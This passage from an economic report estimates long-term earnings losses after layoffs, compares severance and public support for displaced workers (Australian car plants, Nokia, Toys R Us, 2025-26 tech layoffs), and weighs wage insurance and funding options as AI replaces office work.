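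Spain's figure may exaggerate the gap, since its layoff data start in 2007 and cover the financial crisis. Losses in Italy also grew, from about 25% in the 1990s to 40% in the 2010s, apparently because more displaced workers ended up in low-paid temporary jobs.

The countries with the smallest losses tend to have generous welfare systems. VATT's *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a press release from a Finnish research institute, attributes the smaller losses to government help with finding work. That is plausible, but seven countries that differ in many other ways are too few to prove it.

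The American estimates may be too high because of the workers they use for comparison. For the European figures, Bertheau and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who had not lost a job in a mass layoff that year but could change jobs or become unemployed later. The Pennsylvania and Washington studies required comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout. This can double the estimated loss, because people who keep the same job for many years have unusually steady careers.

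### When technology has changed the occupation

Technology can make a job loss more costly even if it didn't cause the layoff. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after displacement in the United States. They used online job advertisements from 2007 and 2017 to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation.

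Braxton and Taska report in a summary of their research that people who switched out of the most exposed occupations account for the larger losses. For example, a bookkeeper might have used the same accounting program for 15 years because her employer didn't ask for anything more. If she loses that job and other companies now want bookkeepers who can manage databases, she may take a lower-paid job as a receptionist.

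German evidence supports this explanation. *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ivanov, 2024), a preliminary paper on plant closures, finds that workers lost more if their occupation's tasks had changed more since they entered it.

AI could have a different effect from the software that Braxton and Taska studied. A displaced bookkeeper can learn a new program if employers want bookkeepers who can use it, but if AI does the bookkeeping, there may be few bookkeeping vacancies left whatever she learns.

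Workers can lose even when technology helps their occupation as a whole. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of what workers do, then linked the results to American earnings records. It found that labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job losses for workers of all kinds. Technology that complements an occupation's work increased employment in that occupation, but still predicted losses for older or highly paid workers already in it. An experienced programmer could therefore lose income to AI while the number of programming jobs grows.

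### Office workers displaced by AI

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so nobody can yet have five years of earnings records for people who lost their jobs to generative AI. Older studies have to serve as a guide for now.

A reasonable estimate is that an office worker laid off after several years in the same job, in a good American job market, suffers a lasting loss of about 10% of pay. This fits the Pennsylvania result for finance and services. Davis and von Wachter also find losses of about 10% between 10 and 20 years after layoffs in economic expansions. The loss would probably be larger in a recession, or for somebody who had to change occupation.

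The layoffs themselves, however, may differ from those studied. Meta cut a tenth of its staff and Tata Consultancy Services about 2%, well below the 30% that most of these studies require for a mass layoff. Smaller cuts let managers choose whom to dismiss. In Pennsylvania, people who left outside mass layoffs recovered their expected earnings within three to five years. This is weak evidence that smaller layoffs do less harm, because many of those people may have quit for better jobs.

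AI could also reduce demand for the same skills at many employers at once. When a Pennsylvania insurer cut its staff in 1982, other insurers still needed claims clerks. If every insurer adopts AI, a displaced clerk can't simply move to a competitor. Losses could exceed those in the older studies, unless cheaper services bring in enough new business to create other work.

The usual method would miss part of that loss. In the earlier example, one clerk loses her job and earns $34,000 while the other stays and earns $44,000. If AI also held the second clerk's pay down to $38,000, researchers would calculate a loss of only $4,000, even though the first clerk would be $10,000 worse off than if AI had affected neither of them.

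The older samples also leave out many of the young workers whom AI seems to affect most, because most follow-up studies require three years of service, which few 22-year-olds have. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes American payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or grew.

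*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated with data to mid-2026) finds a similar pattern. It compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew after early 2023. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of additional exposure, mainly in office support and customer service. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

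Follow-up studies of layoffs can't measure what a graduate loses when nobody hires her, because she has no former salary. Her loss may still be long-lasting. Schmieder and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who start work during a recession earn less for years, partly because they begin at lower-paying employers.

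## Company settlements and public programmes: what displaced workers were paid

A dismissed worker can receive money from her former employer and from the state. The employer may owe her money by law, contract or union agreement. Otherwise, any payment is voluntary, and American companies usually pay only if the worker agrees not to sue. The state may pay unemployment benefits, retraining costs or part of the difference between her old wage and a lower new one.

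### What the law requires

| Country | What the employer must do in a large layoff | What the state pays |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Give 60 days' notice; no severance under federal law | About half of former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks in most states |
| Ireland | Pay two weeks' wages per year of service plus one week, counting at most €600 a week | Up to 60% of former pay, falling in steps over nine months, with a cap |
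| Finland | Negotiate with staff and give notice; no general severance | Roughly 60% to 70% of former pay for up to 500 days in 2009-12; less generous since 2024 |
| India | Pay 15 days' wages per year of service, plus 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund | Very little, mainly for low-paid insured workers |

An American employer that fails to give notice owes up to 60 days' pay and benefits instead. A few states require more. Since 2023, New Jersey has required large employers that carry out a mass layoff to pay each worker a week's wages for each year of service.

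In the earlier Dublin example, the 200 claims clerks earned €40,000 a year, or about €769 a week, so the €600 cap would apply. A clerk with ten years' service would get €12,600, less than four months' pay. If all 200 had ten years' service, the insurer would owe €2.5 million, less than the €3 million it saves in its first year with AI.

India's severance rules exclude managers and better-paid supervisors, and companies sometimes avoid paying by pressing staff to resign. Tata Consultancy Services booked about ₹11.35 billion ($128 million) in severance costs in the quarter to September 2025, when it said it had released around 6,000 people. If the money was only for them, it averaged roughly $21,000 each.

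### Negotiated buyouts at Australian car plants

Australian unions won much more than any of these legal minimums. When Mitsubishi closed its Adelaide car plant in 2008, about 930 people lost their jobs. Manufacturers' Monthly reports that workers voted overwhelmingly for a union-negotiated package of seven weeks' pay plus four and a half weeks for each year of service. A worker with ten years' service would have received a year's pay.

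The money did not guarantee another job. A year later, a survey of 300 former Mitsubishi workers found that 34% had full-time work, over 20% had part-time or casual work and more than 30% had left the workforce, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *The Transition of the Australian Car Manufacturing Sector* (2020). Mitsubishi had given only about two months' final notice.

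Ford, General Motors and Toyota gave more than three years' notice before they stopped making cars in Australia in 2016 and 2017. About 14,000 people lost their jobs at the carmakers and their suppliers. In *Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry*, Abayasekara, de New and Johnston (2025) report typical redundancy payments of A$80,000 to A$117,000.

Toyota's formula was four weeks' pay per year of service, up to 90 weeks, plus a loyalty bonus of one week per year. In GoAuto (2014), a company representative said 88% of the workers covered had voted for it. The average worker had 15 years' service and so would get 75 weeks' pay. On a base wage of A$55,000 to A$58,000, that is about A$80,000, the average given in CarsGuide's *Toyota factory workers get a $200 million payout*. A union official told CarsGuide that 95% of the workers would have given up the payment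 to keep their jobs.

Governments and the three carmakers also provided more than A$380 million in support, according to First 5000's *Positive results for automotive industry transition support*. That is about A$27,000 per lost job, though some may have gone to businesses rather than workers.

### What happened to the car workers

The Australian government reported that 85% of former car workers in the job market were working. But 17% of those surveyed had left the job market, so only about 71% of the whole group had work. Around half of those jobs were full-time, while 41% were casual or of some other kind. About 37% of the group therefore had full-time jobs outside that category. A union official gave InDaily (2019) a similar figure, saying that only 34% of former workers at Holden, General Motors' Australian brand, had secure work.

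Some of the surveys behind the official figures had low response rates. In South Australia, for example, 325 of 1,440 workers completed the final survey.

Abayasekara and colleagues avoid this problem by using tax records. They compare 4,115 manual workers who had been in the industry near the closed plants with people in the same occupations in other industries and areas. Lower-skilled workers who still had a salary earned 36% less than expected in 2017-18, 26% less in 2019-20 and 20% less in 2021-22. Their employment rate was 7.4 percentage points lower than expected in 2018-19, and the gap had narrowed to 2.6 points three years later. The sample includes some people who kept their jobs, so those who were dismissed probably had larger losses.

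With the missing years estimated from those on either side, the lost pay adds up to about 1.4 years' wages over five years. For someone on Toyota's base wage, that is roughly A$77,000, so the average payment of A$80,000 covered about five years of lower pay. It left almost nothing for later years or for long periods without a job.

The payments also increased with skill, although higher-skilled workers lost less. Young, skilled workers recovered their former earnings within two years, while older, lower-skilled workers were still earning almost 30% less than expected after five years. Use of mental health services did not rise, and Abayasekara and colleagues think on-site counselling and the long notice period may explain this.

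### Nokia's Bridge programme

About 11,800 people left Nokia in Finland in seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012, after the iPhone and Android phones had taken much of its market. According to *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024), employees who left voluntarily before negotiations ended typically received between 6 and 18 months' salary, depending on length of service.

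In 2011 Nokia added the Bridge programme, which was open to staff in the affected units regardless of length of service. It offered job coaching, training and grants of €10,000 to €25,000 for people who started a business. About 18,000 people took part worldwide, 5,000 of them in Finland. In Romania, where Nokia closed a factory with about 2,200 workers, unions negotiated three months' salary plus one month for each year of service (Evertiq, *Nokia agrees to package for laid off workers*, 2011).

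In April 2011 Nokia planned to lay off 1,400 employees in Finland and transfer 1,500 to the consultancy Accenture, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks restructuring.

Nokia reported that 60% of Bridge participants had found their next step by the time they left the company. But Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared former Nokia workers with similar people who lost jobs at other Finnish companies at about the same time. Three years later, the Nokia group was five percentage points more likely to be unemployed, and its fall in income was about 10% larger.

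| Position three years after the layoffs | Without a degree | With a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 25% | 15% |
| Outside the labour force | 12% | 6% |
| Running their own business | 3% | 9% |

Another Finnish study, *Structural Change in the ICT Sector* (2021), found that more than three-quarters of former Nokia employees had new jobs and 9.6% were unemployed. This may only be because they had longer to look for work.

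To test Bridge itself, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared people who left before and after it began. They found no improvement in unemployment or income. Among graduates, the share who started a business rose by about two percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise. Fewer of the new firms survived than others in Finland, but those that did grew about as much.

The severance could still have helped workers by replacing lost income, even if it didn't help them find jobs. Nokia had also paid more than comparable employers. Five years after the layoffs, its former workers had about the same income as the comparison group, so part of their larger loss came from losing that higher pay.

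### Toys R Us and unpaid severance

The American toy chain Toys R Us liquidated its stores in June 2018, leaving about 30,000 workers without severance. Workers' groups said the company owed the workers $75 million, or an average of $2,500 each. After months of protest, the private equity firms KKR and Bain Capital, two of the chain's former owners, each put $10 million into a hardship fund. D'Innocenzio (2018) reports in *Former Toys R Us workers to get $20M in hardship fund* that the law did not require these payments.

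Nearly 20,000 people received letters inviting them to apply for payments, which Retail Dive reports ranged from $200 to more than $12,000. If all of them had applied, the average payment would have been about $1,000. There is no systematic record of what work they found.

Toys R Us's owners had bought the chain in 2005 in a deal that left it with billions of dollars of debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laid off Toys R Us workers to receive severance payments* (2018). In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on the company's property are usually paid before staff seeking severance, and little may remain. New Jersey, where Toys R Us had its headquarters, passed its severance law after this case. But a legal right to severance is worth little if the employer has no money. In Ireland, a state fund pays the legal minimum when an employer is insolvent.

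### Technology layoffs in 2025 and 2026

| Company | Jobs cut | Terms for most American employees |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 | 90 days on full pay to find another job inside the company, then severance |
| Block, February 2026 | More than 4,000 | 20 weeks' pay plus one week per year of service, six months' health cover and $5,000 |
| Meta, May 2026 | About 8,000 | 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks per year of service, and 18 months' health insurance premiums |

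Fortune (2026) reports the terms at Block, a payments company, and Quartz (2026) describes a memo that sets out Meta's. The American Bazaar reports that Meta's health cover lasts three times as long as it did in the company's earlier layoffs. At average American prices, 18 months of family premiums would cost around $40,000, about as much as a customer service worker earns in a year.

IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* states that California's notice law requires about eight of Meta's 16 weeks of severance. This is a little misleading, because the law requires 60 days' notice, and an employer that gives it is not legally required to pay severance.

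Block expected to spend $450 million to $500 million on severance, according to NewsX, or somewhat over $110,000 per dismissed worker. Terms elsewhere are less clear. Oracle cut up to 30,000 jobs in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and *‘We are grateful’* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports concern about severance among the company's dismissed employees.

Oracle, Microsoft and Google have also offered voluntary buyouts, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs*.

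The published packages are probably better than average, because companies have more reason to announce generous terms. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), an analysis of 50 company statements since 2022 by the public relations site Everything-PR, found that 48 included the size of the cuts but only 25 included the amount of severance pay. Only 12 mentioned help with visas, which matters to foreign employees who may have to leave the country if they can't find another job.

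Several groups can miss out:

- **Contractors and outsourced staff.** In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Google replied that they worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.
- **Employees abroad.** Meta's terms outside the United States vary by country.
- **People dismissed for poor performance.** Business Insider reported in early 2025 that Microsoft had dismissed some employees on these grounds without severance.

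An outsourced support agent in Manila who loses her job when an American client switches to AI has no claim on the client's severance plan.

### Do profitable companies pay better?

If profitable companies compensated workers well without pressure, governments would have less reason to intervene. The next table compares the severance pay a worker with ten years' service would receive.

| Case | Severance pay |
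|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, Adelaide | 52 weeks |
| Toyota, Melbourne | 50 weeks |
| Meta | 36 weeks |
| Block | 30 weeks |
| New Jersey's legal minimum | 10 weeks |
| Toys R Us | None, apart from the hardship fund |

Block was doing well when it made its cuts. Chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote in his memo, "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble" (Payment Expert (2026)). For this worker, Block's severance pay was three times New Jersey's minimum. The contrast with Toys R Us shows that a company can pay severance only if it has the money.

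The two car plants were closing, but union agreements led both to give workers more weeks of pay than Meta or Block did. Profit therefore doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. The plants' parent companies were still in business and could afford the payments, so their finances mattered more than the plants' own.

Nokia ran the Bridge programme even though it made an operating loss of €2.3 billion in 2012, according to the BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia*. It had a strong reason to avoid another public fight, because its decision to close a factory in Bochum, Germany, in 2008, when it was very profitable, had led to large demonstrations and calls for a boycott. Nokia eventually agreed to a €200 million settlement for about 2,300 workers there, or some €87,000 each.

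These well-known cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that a company must be solvent to pay well, and that unions, the law and fear for its reputation matter more to how much it pays. At technology companies, competition for skilled staff may also raise payments. Call centre agents are less likely to have any of these advantages.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Public programmes could help workers whose employers pay little. The United States has tried this since the 1960s through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs because of international trade.

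Some of the officials who decided which groups of workers qualified approved more applications than others, so similar workers could get different decisions largely by chance. The economist Benjamin Hyman used these differences in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) to estimate the effect of approval. Over ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period, which suggests that the new skills or contacts lost their value over time.

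TAA also offered wage insurance to people aged 50 or over, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A worker who went from earning $40,000 to $34,000 would get $3,000 a year. Recipients didn't have to retrain, but their new job had to pay less than about $50,000, which would exclude most software developers.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit of 50, using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 companies. Other rules, particularly for disability insurance, also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference at that age among workers whose TAA applications had failed.

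Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just below the age limit, who earned $68,630 on average. They gained mainly because they found work about three months sooner. Their new jobs were no better or worse than those of ineligible workers.

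The programme appears to have paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. The size of the earnings gain is less certain. According to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, the comparison for workers without TAA approval showed a drop of about $14,000 by the end of the fourth year. If the other rules that change at age 50 affected approved workers less than unapproved ones, the $18,000 figure is too high.

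An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance would be the easier choice for older workers, who have fewer years to use new training. Wage insurance has worked less well in other countries. A Canadian trial had modest effects, partly because many people could not find the required full-time job within 26 weeks. A German scheme required people to apply before starting work, and few joined.

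Wage insurance could also be less effective than expected if AI reduced the number of jobs available. A subsidy can help one worker find a job sooner, but if many people are competing for the same vacancies, some of her gain comes from taking a job another applicant would have got. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not cover such effects.

New applicants in the United States cannot use either scheme. The Labor Department lost its power to approve new groups of workers in July 2022, and several bills to restore it have failed. Even before then, TAA covered only losses caused by trade, so a worker replaced by software in her own office would not have qualified.

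### The European fund

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund covers job losses caused by automation. Since 2021, an EU country has been able to apply when a restructuring displaces at least 200 workers, so the Dublin insurer's 200 clerks would just meet the threshold. The fund pays part of the cost of training, job search help and business grants, but doesn't replace lost wages or pay the employer's share of redundancy costs.

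The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund provides little money per worker. In 2013 it granted €9.8 million to help about 3,700 people who had lost jobs at Nokia and its suppliers in Finland, or around €2,600 each. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's maximum annual budget from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices. At the Nokia rate, €30 million would help only about 11,000 people a year. The fund's current rules run to the end of 2027.

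European Commission evaluations report that roughly 50% to 60% of participants found work. These figures don't show how many would have found work without the fund, so the evidence is much weaker than for the American programmes.

### The gap for one worker and for 10,000

An American worker who earns $40,000 a year and loses her job after ten years would lose $56,000 in earnings if unemployment is low and $112,000 if it is above 8%, according to the estimates by Davis and von Wachter described earlier.

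Severance of one week's pay for each year of service gives her about $7,700. Unemployment benefits at half her former pay add $7,700 if she claims for 20 weeks in a strong job market, or $10,000 if she claims for 26 weeks in a weak one. These payments leave about $41,000 of her loss uncovered in the strong market and $94,000 in the weak one.

The next table shows the gap under different severance formulas. The last column shows the public revenue needed to close the gap for 10,000 such workers, spread over 20 years at 5% interest. In each cell, the first figure is for the strong market and the second is for the weak one.

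| Severance formula | Gap per worker | Annual revenue for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 / $102,000 | $39 million / $82 million |
| One week per year of service | $41,000 / $94,000 | $33 million / $76 million |
| Meta's | $21,000 / $74,000 | $17 million / $60 million |
| Toyota's | $10,000 / $64,000 | $8 million / $51 million |

The $10 billion campus in the earlier example paid $50 million a year in local taxes. If workers received severance of one week's pay per year of service, about two-thirds of that tax revenue would close the gap for 10,000 workers in the strong market. In the weak market, closing the gap would take the taxes from one and a half such campuses.

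That is for a single group of 10,000. If another 10,000 people lost their jobs every year, the government would need about $406 million for each new group in the strong market, equal to the local taxes from eight campuses, and $943 million in the weak one, equal to the local taxes from 19. Loudoun County expects to collect more than either amount from its data centres in 2026, but to pay for such a programme it would have to give up much of what it now spends on schools and tax cuts.

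The calculation ignores income tax and health insurance. The earnings records behind the loss estimates may already include some severance, in which case the true gap is larger. But the strong-market figure does not depend much on the choice of study. A lasting 10% pay cut, the estimate given earlier for office workers, would cost this worker about $50,000 over 20 years.

Besides cash payments, wage insurance could help close the gap. If it raised this worker's earnings by $9,000, half the effect that Hyman and colleagues found, her $41,000 gap would shrink by more than a fifth, perhaps at no net cost to the government. Funding it would be a better use of the first dollars of data centre revenue than an equal payment to every resident.

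### Payments tied to the machines

None of these settlements gave workers a share of the technology that replaced them. Apple's iPhone took much of Nokia's market, but Nokia and the Finnish state paid the compensation.

Block's dismissed staff came closest to receiving a share of the gains, because they were paid partly in company stock. Their shares continued to vest until the end of May, and Kurtenbach (2026) reports that the price rose more than 20% in early trading after Dorsey announced the layoffs. If that rise had lasted, an employee with shares worth $50,000 before the announcement would have gained about $10,000. Contractors without shares would not have benefited from the rise.

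American dockworkers won payments linked more directly to machines. In 1960 West Coast shipping employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for the freedom to introduce new equipment, and the money funded early retirement and guaranteed earnings. On the East Coast, employers began paying a charge on each ton of cargo that arrived in containers. By 2011, eligible workers received an average of $15,500 a year each from this "container royalty", according to the employers' association.

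The container royalty was a charge on use, like the proposed charges on AI described earlier. It didn't depend on who owned the equipment, and neither deal gave the dockworkers ownership of cranes or ships. The dockworkers could demand the royalty because a strike would close the ports. It went mainly to people who still worked there, and did nothing for those who might have been hired if ships had still needed large crews to unload them.

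Philippine law entitles workers replaced by machines to severance pay without a strike. An employer that dismisses people because it has installed labour-saving devices must pay them at least one month's wages per year of service, twice the rate for layoffs made to prevent losses. The employer owes this money regardless of who owns the devices. If an American retailer replaces a Manila call centre with AI, the retailer and the AI developer owe the agents nothing under this rule. The call centre company may argue that it owes only the lower rate because it has lost a client.
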